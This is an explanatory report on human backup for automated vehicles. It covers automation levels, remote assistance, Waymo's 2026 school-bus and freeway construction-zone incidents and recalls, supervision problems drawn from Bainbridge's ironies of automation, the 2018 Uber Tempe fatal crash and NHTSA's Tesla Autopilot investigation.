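# Human takeover from automated vehicles in rare situations, medical emergencies and crashes, and the staff who remain

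## Levels of automation and the people who can take over

An automated vehicle steers, brakes and accelerates by itself for all or part of a trip. Current systems cannot handle every traffic situation that a human driver can (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026, *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles*), so people have to be able to step in. They may be in the driver's seat, at a screen in another state or in a tow truck, or they may be police officers who reach the scene first. Some have only seconds to act, while others have a poor view of the road or no controls, and whether the backup is adequate depends largely on these limits.

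On 12 January 2026, shortly before eight in the morning, an empty Waymo robotaxi (a driverless taxi) approached a school bus in Austin, Texas. The bus was picking up children on the other side of an undivided road, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. Texas law requires drivers to stop for those signals. The robotaxi was the first vehicle to stop, and it sent a question to a remote worker in Novi, Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No". The robotaxi then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out.

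There was no crash, and five other vehicles passed the bus during the same stop. The account comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which had not yet determined the probable cause. Austin's school district had reported other Waymo cars passing its buses since the start of the school year. A month before this trip, Waymo had announced a recall to update the software of 3,067 vehicles.

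In Austin, the software detected the bus, but a person misjudged it. With another kind of car, different people would have been responsible for seeing the bus and stopping for it.

### Who must notice, and who must respond

SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines six levels of driving automation in its standard J3016, from 0 (none) to 5. The levels depend on how much of the "dynamic driving task" a system performs over a sustained period. That task includes steering, controlling speed, detecting and responding to objects and events, and planning manoeuvres. For anyone arranging human backup, the levels differ mainly in who must notice a problem and who must respond to it.

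At Level 2 the system steers and controls speed, but the driver must watch the road throughout and would have to see the school bus and brake. Engadget's *Hands-on (and off) with Mercedes-Benz's upcoming MB.Drive Assist Pro system* describes a typical failure. A Mercedes changing lanes automatically on a Californian highway did not detect a car coming up fast on the left and began to move into its path, so the reviewer grabbed the wheel. A system cannot warn the driver about a car it has not detected. Carmakers sell more capable versions, often with hands-free steering, as "Level 2+" or "Level 2++", but the driver must still watch the road.

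At Level 3, the system must detect a problem, and the driver must respond when it issues a takeover request. Liu Fawang, an official at China's industry ministry, says in China Daily's *L3 autonomous driving takes to city streets* (2026) that the driver need not monitor the road continuously, only respond to a request. In the Level 3 cars that China allows on some roads, drivers may look away briefly, but they may not close their eyes for long, leave the seat or undo the seat belt, according to People's Daily's *China makes significant progress toward commercial application of autonomous driving*. If the car detects any of these violations, it issues a takeover request.

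The step from Level 2 to Level 3 also shifts legal responsibility, but sources differ on how far. S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026) treats the manufacturer as liable from Level 3 upwards, while Liu writes that the law can divide responsibility among the driver, carmaker and supplier.

At Level 4, the system must notice and respond within a set area or set conditions. No driver has to take over, because the system should manage its own failures and bring the vehicle to a safe stop. Waymo describes the Austin car as Level 4, and it did stop safely, but it moved off again after an answer from the worker in Michigan, who had no duty to drive. A Level 4 rating therefore does not remove human error from the trip. A Level 5 car would have the same abilities without limits on place or conditions, but no such car is in sight, according to the International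 Energy Agency's survey *Autonomous vehicles* (2026).

SAE reserves the name automated driving system (ADS) for Levels 3 to 5. Level 2 counts as driver assistance, however much the car does.

### The basic terms

An automated driving system's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which it can work, including roads, speeds and weather. Jacobs reports in *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* that the domain for Drive Pilot, the Level 3 system Mercedes-Benz sold in the United States, was certain stretches of highway in California and Nevada, in clear daylight, at up to 40 mph.

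A takeover request, called a transition demand in UN rules, is a vehicle's signal for the person in the driver's seat to resume driving. Digital Trends' *Mercedes Drive Pilot Test Drive*, a review from the time of the German launch, reports that Drive Pilot issued one when it detected an emergency vehicle because it could not distinguish an ambulance trying to pass from a police car signaling the driver to pull over.

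If the vehicle cannot continue the trip, it has to reach a minimal risk condition, meaning a stable stopped state. The driving that gets it there is called the minimal risk manoeuvre. In the Japanese-language People's Daily article *中国の自動運転技術の商業化応用に向けた決定的な一歩* (2026), a manager at the Chinese carmaker Changan explains that a backup system in its Level 3 model slows the car steadily and stops it if the main controller or the steering fails. The car may still be in danger after it stops, for example if it is standing in a live traffic lane.

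Remote assistance and remote driving are easy to confuse. In remote assistance, a person gives a driverless vehicle information or advice, and the vehicle keeps driving itself; the "No" from Michigan is an example. In remote driving, a person steers, brakes or accelerates the vehicle in real time, as when an operator guides a shuttle around a broken-down lorry over a video link and then hands the driving back to the system. Shi and colleagues distinguish the two by how the vehicle's software uses what the person sends. They also note a third category, "remote intervention", in which the operator orders a safe stop, releases a waiting vehicle or switches the system off.

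Under SAE's definition, a person inside the vehicle, such as a staff member, counts as a remote driver if they drive it from somewhere other than the driver's seat and without its built-in controls. Several other bodies require a remote driver to be outside the vehicle, so it is worth checking which definition a permit or contract uses.

### The possible human backups

The table sets out the people who can step in. The times are orders of magnitude, and a particular service may differ.

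| Person | Where they are | What they can see | What they can control | Time they have |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervising driver (Level 2) | Driver's seat | The road, directly and all the time | Steering, brakes and accelerator | Seconds, often with no warning |
| Driver on call (Level 3) | Driver's seat | The road, once they look up | Steering, brakes and accelerator | Seconds after a takeover request |
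| Safety driver (test vehicle) | Usually the driver's seat | The road and the system's displays | Steering, brakes and accelerator | Seconds, often with no warning |
| Remote assistant | A control centre, perhaps in another state | Camera pictures and other data from the vehicle | Answers, advice and permission for a manoeuvre | Seconds to minutes, often while the vehicle waits |
| Remote driver | Usually a control centre | Video, with some delay | Steering, brakes and accelerator, over a network | Seconds once the vehicle is moving |
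| Roadside crew | A depot or van in the service area, then the scene | The vehicle and its surroundings, after arrival | Towing, repair and, if the vehicle has controls, driving it away | Minutes or longer |
| First responder (police, fire, ambulance) | The scene, after a call or by chance | The whole scene, including anyone hurt | Traffic, people and access to the vehicle | Minutes to arrive, then sometimes seconds |
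| Attendant | On board | The passengers and part of the road | Care of passengers, and perhaps a stop button or a call to the control centre | Seconds in a passenger's emergency |

The supervising driver has the best view and the most control, but the least time. A driver on call gets a warning, which IEA gives as ten seconds for Drive Pilot, but must first work out what is happening. A remote assistant usually deals with a vehicle that has already stopped, so there is less time pressure and the view matters more. The NTSB's preliminary account does not describe what the worker in Michigan had on the screen. This is a serious gap for anyone who wants to learn from the case, because the remedy depends on whether the worker answered carelessly or had a bad picture.

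Descriptions of the technology also give less attention to the people in the lower rows. Salvador (2026), in *Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics*, summarises research from George Washington University which found that robotaxi fleets can still need remote assistance, field response, maintenance, cleaning and customer support. One worker may serve several vehicles, and much of the labour saving depends on that ratio. Police officers or firefighters, who do not work for the company, have occasionally had to deal with stuck robotaxis in San Francisco (Liberal.gr, *Waymo*, 2026).

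### What is in service in late 2026

The IEA estimates that around half of the new cars sold worldwide in 2025 had Level 2 driver assistance, up from under 1% ten years earlier. Most of these systems still require drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. Hands-free systems were in 10% of the cars sold in China that year and 6% of those sold in the United States.

Carmakers have pulled back from Level 3 in the countries where it first went on sale. Mercedes-Benz offered Drive Pilot in Germany from May 2022, at first up to 60 km/h and later up to 95 km/h. Auto.cz's *Drive Pilot předběhl dobu, připouští Mercedes-Benz* reports that the company then left the system out of the updated S-Class and EQS, citing lukewarm demand and high production costs, and that its chief technology officer now concedes the system came too early. BMW does not offer its own Level 3 system on the updated 7 Series,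 also because of weak demand (Padeanu, 2026, *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving*). Buyers got too little for their money. S&P Global puts the price at €6,000 to €7,000 for a feature that worked on few roads and often switched itself off.

China, by contrast, has begun approving Level 3 cars, though they are not yet on general sale. In December 2025 its industry ministry approved two models, one from Changan and one from BAIC's Arcfox brand. The Arcfox may drive itself in Beijing at up to 80 km/h on designated highways and urban expressways, and the Changan in Chongqing at up to 50 km/h in congestion. In February 2026 People's Daily reported that ordinary consumers could book a ride in either model but could not buy one. A second round of approvals was under way in October, according to Zaobao's Chinese-language report *中国工信部司长：自动驾驶即将进入商业化推广阶段* (2026). TechNode's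 *China makes mandatory L3/L4 autonomous-driving standard public* (2026) reports that a mandatory national safety standard for Levels 3 and 4, which also covers remote assistance, takes effect on 1 July 2027.

So a private buyer in late 2026 will find hardly any new car, and perhaps none, with a working Level 3 system. Engadget's November review says that the cars people can own offer driver assistance only. More Level 3 systems are on the way:

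- Volkswagen is testing on public roads in Hefei and wants its technology ready by 2027, according to Xinhua's *Volkswagen begins Level 3 autonomous driving road tests in east China* (2026).
- BYD has a permit to test at up to 120 km/h, and one of its executives has named 2028 as a possible date for commercial use, according to TechNode's *BYD secures permit for Level 3 driving tests at 120 km/h* (2026).
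- Ford and General Motors have both announced systems for 2028, as TimesLIVE's *Ford to offer its first hands-off driver-assistance system in 2028* (2026) reports.
- Mercedes-Benz is working on a version for speeds up to 130 km/h and has given no date.

Until those arrive, the driver on call exists mainly in pilot schemes, test fleets and cars sold earlier.

The number of robotaxis worldwide more than doubled in 2025, to about 8,000 in around 20 cities, according to the IEA. Most were in China and the United States. Waymo alone had roughly 4,000 cars by October 2026 and reportedly aims for 8,000 by the end of that year and 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). It operates in 15 US metropolitan areas (Herger, 2026, *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*).

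Tesla's fleet is harder to size because cars on the Texas register of driverless vehicles may not be carrying passengers, as Teslarati's *Tesla's Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026) points out. On 17 November 2026, the register listed 1,507 Teslas and 1,321 Waymo cars. Distance gives a better sense of experience. Tesla's robotaxis passed one million miles without a safety monitor in September, when Waymo had more than 200 million, according to Teslarati's *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone* (2026). In the San Francisco Bay Area, California's rules still require a safety driver in every Tesla robotaxi, according to UA.News' *Tesla names timeline for unsupervised FSD launch in the US* (2026).

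Tesla's Cybercab has no steering wheel or pedals, so neither its passengers nor a roadside crew can get in and drive it in the ordinary way. It now carries the public in Austin and Dallas, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas* (2026). Tesla has also begun inviting selected customers to buy one, with the first deliveries due in December.

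The numbers are smaller elsewhere. Dubai and Abu Dhabi have commercial robotaxis. The Chinese operators WeRide and Apollo Go have pilot projects in Switzerland, according to IMO (2026), a mobility institute at the University of St. Gallen. Driverless trucks began operating commercially on US public roads in 2025.

### The order of the work

Planning human backup for any of these vehicles has to start with the vehicle's limits, which determine what help it will need and how soon. Someone then has to stay ready to help. A Level 2 driver does this by watching the road, and a Level 3 driver by staying awake and in the seat. The plan also has to cover the handover and what happens if the driver does not respond, perhaps because of illness. A vehicle without a driver needs remote support instead. Every vehicle needs procedures for crashes and emergency scenes, and some, such as school buses, may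 need staff on board for the passengers. Because a person gave the wrong answer in Austin, the whole arrangement needs testing, including the people.

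## Deciding which situations the vehicle cannot handle alone

A company can list the roads, speeds and weather that suit its vehicles much more easily than the situations within those limits that the vehicles cannot handle. It often learns of such a situation only from an incident. Waymo's robotaxis drove into freeway construction zones thirteen times in April and May 2026. They did so again in the autumn, after a recall meant to prevent it.

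Roadworks are common on freeways, and the US road safety regulator does not accept that emergency scenes are edge cases, though developers call both edge cases. When planning human backup, whether the software can handle a situation matters more than how rare it is.

### Why unusual scenes are hard

An automated driving system builds a picture of its surroundings from cameras, radar, lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and usually a detailed map. It then predicts what other road users will do and picks a path. For much of this, it uses models trained on recorded driving, which are most reliable in situations that appear often in the recordings.

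Recordings of rare events are scarce. Waymo researchers searched for kinds of events that make up less than 0.03% of everyday driving and collected about 12 hours of recordings for *WOD-E2E* (2025), a public dataset of difficult driving scenes.

Many hard scenes consist of familiar things in an unfamiliar arrangement. The training data may include many cones, lorries and flashing lights, but no line of cones across a lane at dusk behind a lorry still moving with the traffic. The software has to work out that the cones form a barrier, even though a car would fit between them.

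The vehicle may also misclassify an object with high confidence. A model that sorts objects into fixed categories must assign one even to an object that belongs to none of them. Its confidence score mostly reflects how much better the chosen category fits than the others, so the score can be high for an object quite unlike anything in the training data.

A car's goals can also conflict. It has to avoid collisions, obey signs, keep out of closed lanes and let other traffic through. These goals agree on most trips, and engineers can weight them without much trouble. At a lane closure, however, keeping clear of a merging lorry may mean steering towards the cones, and weights that worked well on open road can then lead the car to make the wrong choice.

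Some cues need social understanding. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, describes the Californian "traffic break", in which a patrol car weaves slowly across all the lanes with its lights on to hold back the traffic behind. He had never heard of it when he moved to the state, but he slowed down because he guessed that the officer swerving in front of him wanted him to. No sign or road marking gives that instruction. Hand signals are also difficult because a driver must judge whether the person waving cars through a red light has the authority to do so. Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, says in WPXI's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026) that an automated vehicle can identify everything on the roadway and still fail to understand the context.

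### Stuck, unaware or mistaken

A vehicle that meets such a scene can fail in three ways. Its software may recognise that the vehicle is stuck and request help. It may miss the problem and drive on. Or it may detect the problem and choose the wrong response.

A vehicle requests help only when it detects that it needs it. A control centre that waits for requests therefore offers no protection when the software misses or misjudges a hazard, however many people work there.

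This affects who can serve as backup. A stuck robotaxi can usually wait for an answer, but if the software has missed a hazard, only people already watching can help: a supervising driver, a safety driver, or someone outside the car who is able to act. If the software has detected the hazard and chosen badly, engineers can make the detection itself trigger a stop or a request for help. The Austin robotaxi requested help at the school bus and got a wrong answer, so a vehicle that recognises its difficulty can still be unsafe if the reply is wrong.

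If cars ask for help more often, the remote staff quickly become burdened with unnecessary calls. Suppose the software cannot handle one scene in 100,000. A monitor in the car catches 99% of those scenes but also raises a false alarm in one ordinary scene in 1,000. For every real problem, the staff would then receive about 100 calls from cars that were fine, and they might well start answering without paying attention. With a stricter threshold, the monitor would raise fewer false alarms but miss more real problems.

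In the opinion article *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules*, Tsipursky (2026) proposes that regulators test this ability directly. Companies would have to show that a vehicle recognises situations outside its normal range, takes a safe default action and gives authorised people a reliable way to intervene. The proposal is good, but a test can include only situations that somebody has thought of.

### The heavy tail

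Companies usually fix a weakness after a vehicle has encountered it. How much this improves safety depends on how the remaining risk is spread across types of hazard. Philip Koopman, who studies self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018) that the risk may have a "heavy tail", meaning a very large number of hazard types that are each extremely rare but together account for much of the danger.

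For example, a hypothetical fleet has 100 dangerous incidents a year. Ten common hazards cause 50 of them, five each, and 5,000 rare hazards cause the other 50, each occurring once in a hundred years on average.

In the first year the company meets the ten common hazards and about 50 of the rare ones, and its engineers fix every one perfectly. About 4,950 rare hazards remain, and they cause between 49 and 50 incidents in the second year, all of kinds the company has not seen before. After ten years of perfect fixes, the fleet still has about 45 incidents a year. With a fleet ten times the size, the company would find and fix hazards ten times as fast, but it would also have ten times as many incidents while doing so.

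If the ten common hazards had caused all 100 incidents, one year of fixes would have removed them all. At the start, nobody could use incident totals to distinguish this fleet from the other one. The difference appears later, when the other fleet keeps having incidents and most of them are of new kinds.

### What developers answer

Developers dispute the example's assumptions that each fix covers one hazard and that a company discovers a hazard only by encountering it on the road.

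Simulation lets engineers vary a recorded incident, for example by moving the cones closer together, making the road wet or having the lorry brake. They can then run the driving software through thousands of versions of something that happened once. Newer tools generate whole scenes, including the camera and lidar data. In February 2026 Waymo announced such a tool, the Waymo World Model, whose examples include a tornado and an elephant in the road. Someone still has to think of an unusual situation before asking the tool to simulate it, and simulated floodwater or a simulated police officer may not behave like the real thing.

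A second approach uses models that reason about a scene. They are trained on large amounts of text and images as well as driving, so they may recognize a flood or a parade even if their driving data contains none. They produce a path and a short explanation, for example that cones close the lane ahead. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) reported that this improved planning accuracy by up to 12% on difficult cases compared with a model that only predicted the path, which is a useful but modest gain. Nvidia's model ran in 99 milliseconds in a test car, which is fast enough for driving. However, even when the explanation is sensible, the path may not follow from it.

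The developers' best evidence is their crash record. Tsipursky cites a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in which Waymo's robotaxis had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that Waymo itself claims 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes that cause injury. These figures include crashes caused by rare hazards, so those hazards have not cancelled out the cars' advantage in ordinary traffic. But crash figures leave out cases where a robotaxi drives through a work zone and happens to hit nobody, and even Waymo's mileage is low for judging the rarest fatal crashes.

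### Freeway construction zones in 2026

Waymo's freeway service started in November 2025 in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area. On 11 April 2026, one of its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into a planned construction zone, and on 19 April five more did the same. The cars did not recognise the signs, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the US regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The company restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars detect and respond to closures.

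A month later, on 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. Waymo said the software had put too much priority on avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. Waymo would need to change the software's priorities to fix the first problem and improve its detection of construction zones to fix the second. It did not say how many of the seven cars had each problem.

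The filing mentions no request for help in any of the thirteen cases. In CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, passenger Elliot Slade described a trip that May. He recalled construction signs, lights and police in the distance, and said the car sped up. It eventually left the highway for a residential neighbourhood.

Waymo took its cars off freeways on 19 May, and on 8 June it decided to recall all 3,871 that could drive there without a driver. The new software was better at recognising construction zones, gave them more priority over other hazards and slowed the car when it detected that it might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to keep cars out of planned roadworks, and let remote assistants do more for a car that had entered a construction zone. On paper, the remedy dealt with both stated causes and provided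 a backup in case the repair failed.

All the cars had the update by 29 June. According to the filing, cars first returned to freeways on 25 June, but news reports put the return a month later. Holt (2026), in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, reported it on 29 July, and Barmann (2026), in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*, expected the cars back on Bay Area freeways within days. The earlier date may refer to driving without paying passengers.

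Despite the repair, Waymo cars entered closed freeway lanes in eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November, according to TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi*. On 5 November three cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, a car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were running a traffic break, and an officer had to swerve in front of it to slow it down.

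Waymo tightened its operating limits the same day to keep cars away from closed lanes. On 9 November three more cars drove into a construction area marked with cones, as Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn* reports. Waymo said none of the eleven incidents caused a collision or an injury.

On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any freeway in the state, calling the repeated incursions an "imminent hazard to public safety". The ban will remain until Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action, according to Kelety's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). Waymo also stopped commercial freeway rides in its other markets. On 1 December, Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026)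 still described Waymo's cars as off all highways, and no return had been announced by 5 December.

Waymo's return to U.S. freeways looks likely to take longer than a journalist interviewed in KJZZ's *Waymo pulled its driverless cars from all U.S. freeways* (2026) expected. The journalist thought Waymo might be back fairly soon because it had already sent out software updates for these problems. But Waymo filed a new recall over closed freeway lanes on 19 November, and The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the company was still working on the remedy.

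The DMV's view is more convincing than Waymo's description of the episodes as "largely isolated incidents", because the November incidents happened after corrective action for the same problem. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* adds that they happened despite an earlier restriction.

This pattern differs from that of the invented fleet, where each new incident is of a new kind. But "closed lane" covers many different scenes. The ramps in Phoenix had signs, while the lanes that the software failed to recognise in the autumn had been closed by cones, patrol vehicles or construction vehicles, according to Tiền Phong. An update can improve detection of one layout and do little for another. If incidents are counted by layout, even roadworks may have a long tail of rare cases.

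### Hazards that the software had detected

On 20 April an empty Waymo came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that the vehicle detected water that might be too deep to cross and continued at reduced speed. Texas Public Radio reports that floodwater washed a Waymo off a road in San Antonio, which led to a recall. Better detection would not have prevented this, because the software had already detected the possible hazard and responded wrongly.

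The same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was more likely, while it worked on a lasting fix. Even so, CBS News reports that in May the company paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets. By October, Waymo said it had fixed the problem.

Another car made a subtler mistake on 8 May, at a junction where police were directing traffic by hand. It stopped at the line when an officer signalled it to, but passing vehicles then hid the officer from view. When the junction looked clear, the car set off without a new signal and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind the obstruction.

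The software interpreted the gesture correctly but stopped following it once the officer was out of sight. Waymo's earlier recall over school buses, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), covered a similar fault, in which cars stopped but set off again before the bus had switched off its signals. In both cases, the car would have passed a test that ended when it stopped. Waymo says the May crash is the only one it has traced to this fault, and it completed the software update on 6 November.

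### Exclude, slow down, ask or repair

Once a company knows of a condition its car handles poorly, it can keep the car out of that condition, make it slow down, make it stop and ask for help, or improve the software.

Excluding a situation is the fastest response, and it works before anyone understands the cause. On the day of the incident, Waymo restricted driving near possible floods. But exclusion can have serious drawbacks. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) points out that losing freeways could change routes, ride lengths and the cost compared with Uber or Lyft. Koopman told the New York Times, as WPXI reports, that airport trips would be a particular problem.

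The company must also be able to enforce an exclusion. Every freeway is on the map, so it is simple to keep cars off all of them, but much harder to keep cars off only those with a closed lane. Somebody has to know about the closure before the car arrives, and a police traffic break may last only minutes. The narrower limits that Waymo set on 6 November failed within three days.

Slowing down makes sense when the software's confidence is low. At half the speed, a car needs about a quarter of the braking distance, and everyone has more time to react. But a slow car on a freeway is a hazard to the traffic behind it. Slowing down is also not enough when the car should not go on at all, as at the flooded road.

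A car that stops to ask for remote advice can draw on human judgement, provided its software has detected the difficulty and it has somewhere safe to wait. Both conditions are doubtful on a freeway. At 70 mph, a car would travel more than 150 metres during a five-second wait for an answer. Remote advice can therefore help before the car joins a freeway or after it has stopped, but it comes too late for a lane closure that appears just ahead.

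Better software is the only one of the four that restores the full service, and it may also prevent trouble in places where none has yet occurred. But it is the hardest to check. Replaying the thirteen spring incidents could show that the new software would have handled those closures, but not how it would handle a different arrangement of cones. Anyone asked to approve a return should want results from closures that the engineers did not use to build the fix, and a count of incursions that ended without a crash. The DMV has asked Waymo for evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations, but has given no timetable.

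The options work best together. The company excludes the condition at once, repairs the software, and then readmits the condition gradually, at lower speeds and with a person watching. Waymo is still testing on freeways outside California with trained specialists behind the wheel. These specialists cannot rely on the car to alert them when it needs help, because the software may miss the next closed lane as it missed the earlier ones. They therefore have to watch the road even during long stretches when nothing goes wrong.

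## Keeping a supervising driver ready to act

The specialists in Waymo's freeway cars have much the same task as an ordinary driver using hands-free driver assistance. Both watch a system that nearly always works and must notice when it fails, often without a warning, and correct it within seconds.

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why people supervise automation badly, drawing mainly on industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Bainbridge argues that designers who consider human operators unreliable automate as much of the work as possible. They leave operators the tasks they cannot automate, including the rare and abnormal cases.

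Situations in which a human must take over from automation need more skill than usual, but the operator now has less because the machine does the routine work that used to keep the operator in practice and aware of the state of the plant. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a human, may require the most spending on training.

Most car owners still drive by hand for part of the week, so their skills should fade more slowly than a plant operator's. But a driver rarely has more than a few seconds to work out what has gone wrong, while a plant operator may have several minutes.

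### Why drivers stop watching

Attention declines when little happens. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked volunteers to watch a pointer step around a blank clock face and report the occasional double step. They missed more double steps after the first half hour. Citing his work, Bainbridge wrote that even highly motivated people cannot watch such a display effectively for much longer than half an hour. A road is more interesting than a clock face, so this is not a firm limit for drivers. But the system failures a supervising driver watches for may be far rarer than Mackworth's double steps.

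Drivers may also lose situation awareness, which *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Liang, Kästle and colleagues, 2025) describes as how well a driver perceives, understands and anticipates the surroundings. Someone who is only supervising can look at the road without keeping track of a lorry in the next lane, as they would have to if they were steering, and then has to find it before swerving. Plant operators knew this problem well, and Bainbridge reports that they would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for what the process was doing.

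Drivers trust an automated system more with each uneventful trip. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reviews research on "automation complacency", the tendency to monitor an automated system too little, typically because it seldom fails. People get worse at detecting failures as failures become rarer.

Making the system more reliable can make the car more dangerous if the driver becomes less attentive. Suppose a system needs the driver to intervene once in 1,000 trips, and the driver misses one failure in 100. That gives one crash in 100,000 trips. Engineers then make the system ten times as reliable. The driver relaxes because failures now occur only once in 10,000 trips, and misses one in five. That gives one crash in 50,000 trips, twice the original rate. These figures are invented, but they show why a developer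 cannot assume that drivers will supervise equally well as the software improves.

A driver may also be mistaken about what the car is doing, which is called mode confusion. The car may be steering and controlling its speed, or only controlling its speed, and on a straight road the two feel alike. In *Ford's hands-free BlueCruise under federal safety review following fatal crashes*, Jacobs describes research that Ford did before launching its hands-free system. In a trial of General Motors' Super Cruise, 80% of participants missed critical cues when the system disengaged, and a quarter assumed that the car could steer itself if it lost the lane markings. In Ford's own studies in 2019, more than half of the participants pressed the wrong buttons or wrongly believed that the system would correct a drift out of the lane.

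The last mechanism is loss of practice. Bainbridge noted that physical skills deteriorate without use, especially the judgement of how much to move a control and when. She also described a concern that the people monitoring the first automated plants were relying on skills from years of manual work, which later generations would not have. Drivers who learn in cars with hands-free steering may similarly lack manual skills. So far, however, the federal crash investigations have mostly found drivers who were not watching or did not know which mode was on, rather than drivers whose skills had deteriorated.

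### The Tempe crash, second by second

On 18 March 2018, just before ten at night, a Volvo SUV that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across a road with a 45 mph limit, away from any crosswalk. The road was dry and had street lighting. The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes, with a safety driver alone at the wheel. The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data and a camera facing the driver.

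| Seconds before impact | The software | The safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects her; classified as a vehicle, not in the car's path | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Lidar detects an unknown object; predicted to stay still | Looking down |
| 4.2 | Vehicle; predicted to stay still | Looking down |
| 3.9 | Vehicle; predicted to continue along the next lane | Looking down |
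| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and unknown object | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Bicycle; predicted to stay still | Looking down |
| 2.5 | Bicycle; predicted to continue along the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path; no room to steer around it; a one-second delay on braking begins | Looks up at about 1 second |
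| 0.2 | Delay ends; sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages when the driver steers | Turns the wheel, at 39 mph |
| 0.7 after impact | Off | Brakes |

The radar detected Herzberg in time, but the software could not determine that she was crossing. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not use her movement to predict her path. Its designers had also not accounted for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber knew that people crossed this way, because it trained its safety drivers to watch for them, and the drivers told investigators that they encountered them routinely. The company had left the driver a task that its software could not do, as Bainbridge described.

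Uber's software deliberately delayed braking in emergencies, which it defined as situations where avoiding a collision required very hard braking, above about 0.7 g. The one-second delay was meant to prevent a violent stop after a false alarm and let the driver take over, but the software did not alert her when it began. If the permitted braking could still prevent the crash after the delay, the car would apply it. If not, the car would sound an alert and slow gradually, without braking hard to make the impact less severe.

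The driver's phone had been streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the console, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet that controls the test system, but its log recorded no interaction before the crash.

The NTSB calculated that Herzberg would have come into an attentive driver's normal field of view 3.9 seconds before impact, as the car left a curve, and that full braking within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped the car in time. The board concluded that an attentive driver would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

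Trust built up over earlier trips explains the driver's distraction better than declining vigilance during the trip, because the show was already playing before the car left the depot. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and the board called her long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. She also clearly broke Uber's ban on phones, but she was hardly an exception. Uber had caught 18 safety drivers breaking that rule between April 2017 and February 2018, even though it seldom checked.

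The NTSB named the driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also found that Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its drivers and lack of measures against complacency contributed, and traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. Uber had no safety division and no dedicated safety manager. The cars had cameras facing the driver, but supervisors rarely reviewed the video. In autumn 2017 the company had stopped sending a second person in each car, which allowed it to run more cars. The board also listed Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing as contributing factors.

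### Tesla Autopilot

The same problem affects far more people in cars sold to the public. Tesla's Autopilot is a Level 2 system that combines adaptive cruise control with steering that follows the lane. NHTSA began investigating it in 2021 because Teslas using it had hit emergency vehicles, and later widened the inquiry. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), which closed that investigation, covers 956 reported crashes. Investigators set aside 489 of them for reasons such as insufficient data, another vehicle being at fault or Autopilot being off.

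They sorted the remaining 467 crashes into three groups. In 211, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid, or at least hit less hard. In 145, the car left a slippery road. In the other 111, it left the road after the driver accidentally switched off the automated steering.

NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports that the frontal crashes killed 14 people. Investigators could measure how long the hazard had been visible in 109 of the crashes. It was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of these, including 19 in which it was visible for more than ten. Among 135 crashes with data on the driver's response, 82% of drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all, and 78% steered that late or not at all.

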